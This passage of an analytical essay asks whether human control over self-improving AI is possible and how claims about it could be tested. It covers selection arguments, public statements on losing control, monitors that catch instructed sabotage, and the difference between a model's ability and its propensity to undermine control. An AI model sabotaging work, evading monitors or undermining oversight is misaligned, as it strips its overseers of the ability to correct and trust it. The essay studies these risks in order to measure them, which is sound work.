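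In an online exchange with Ellen, one critic argued that these considerations show at most that control is impossible in practice, not that it is logically impossible. The critic pointed out that societies can resist an advantageous choice for generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen replied that humans are a poor guide to self-sufficient machines, and that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. This is reasonable as policy, but it means the case depends on evidence about rates and mechanisms, which is still missing.

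Researchers could test part of the claim without AGI. They could let self-copying programs compete on an isolated computer, have a control program remove harmful ones, and measure how its success changes as the population becomes more complex. A steady decline would somewhat support Landry and Ellen. Stable control would count against the claim that selection always overcomes control, though they could reply that the programs were too simple.

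### Two public statements

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports the response of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without limits, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field.

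On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the statement as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

| Statement | Main obstacles to testing it | A more testable version |
|---|---|---|
| People can't control fully unconstrained self-improvement (Wang) | "Fully unconstrained" may make it true by definition | A particular set of limits stops working once AI does a stated share of the research |
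| People can't control an AI 1,000 times smarter (Wang) | No scale for "smarter"; covers every design; the real test may come too late | Overseers catch fewer planted failures as the agent's lead on a named test grows |
| Humans must always keep control (Burnham) | A demand, not a prediction; "control" needs a definition | Named officials can stop a given system within an hour, and surprise drills confirm it |
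| AI may soon improve itself without human direction (Burnham) | "Soon" and "direction" are vague | By a stated date, AI designs and trains a better successor with no human approval along the way |

Wang said only that control was hard to imagine, which is weaker than saying it is impossible, since people have failed to imagine many things that later happened. Wang also argued that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, but this is a value judgement. Proofs and experiments can inform it by showing what would follow from a handover, but they can't establish it.

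Burnham's demand is hard to test for a different reason. No inspection could confirm that people will *always* keep control of a system, though one could reveal that they had lost it. Burnham also wants an international agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Those provisions would help test the more limited versions in the table if they required comparable records.

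### Predictions short of the end

An intermediate prediction is useful if its probability differs between the theories and it can be checked before the danger arrives. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of the sabotage that researchers instruct today's models to attempt. An optimist expects it to catch at least 85% of the next generation's attempts, and a pessimist expects less than 60%. At least one of them will be wrong, and the test requires only a model that developers would build anyway. Repeating it over several generations would show whether oversight is keeping up with the models.

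*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes, among promising research, attempts to estimate how likely each of the best control strategies is to succeed. It also distinguishes an AI's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so. The sabotage test measures only ability, because the researchers tell the model what to attempt. To learn about propensity, they would have to give models an opportunity to undermine control without telling them to, and make sure that the models did not recognise it as a test.

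Even well-chosen predictions would be uninformative if the tests were poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* judges studies by whether they measure the property they claim to measure, cover enough of it, and apply outside the laboratory. It finds weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios overall, but attributes this to immature evaluation methods and warns against reading it as a sign of low risk. Forecasters should therefore agree in advance on what would count as a valid test, because otherwise those whose predictions fail can blame the measurement.

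Some people have tried to settle the matter by betting. In the comments on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader offered to take $1,000 in 2026 and repay $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035. The reader wanted the money first because it would be worthless after a catastrophe or in a future of limitless abundance. The other party saw about a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted better terms to cover that risk. A bet on next year's rate of caught sabotage would avoid both problems, because it would pay out while money still mattered and neither side would have to trust the other for a decade.
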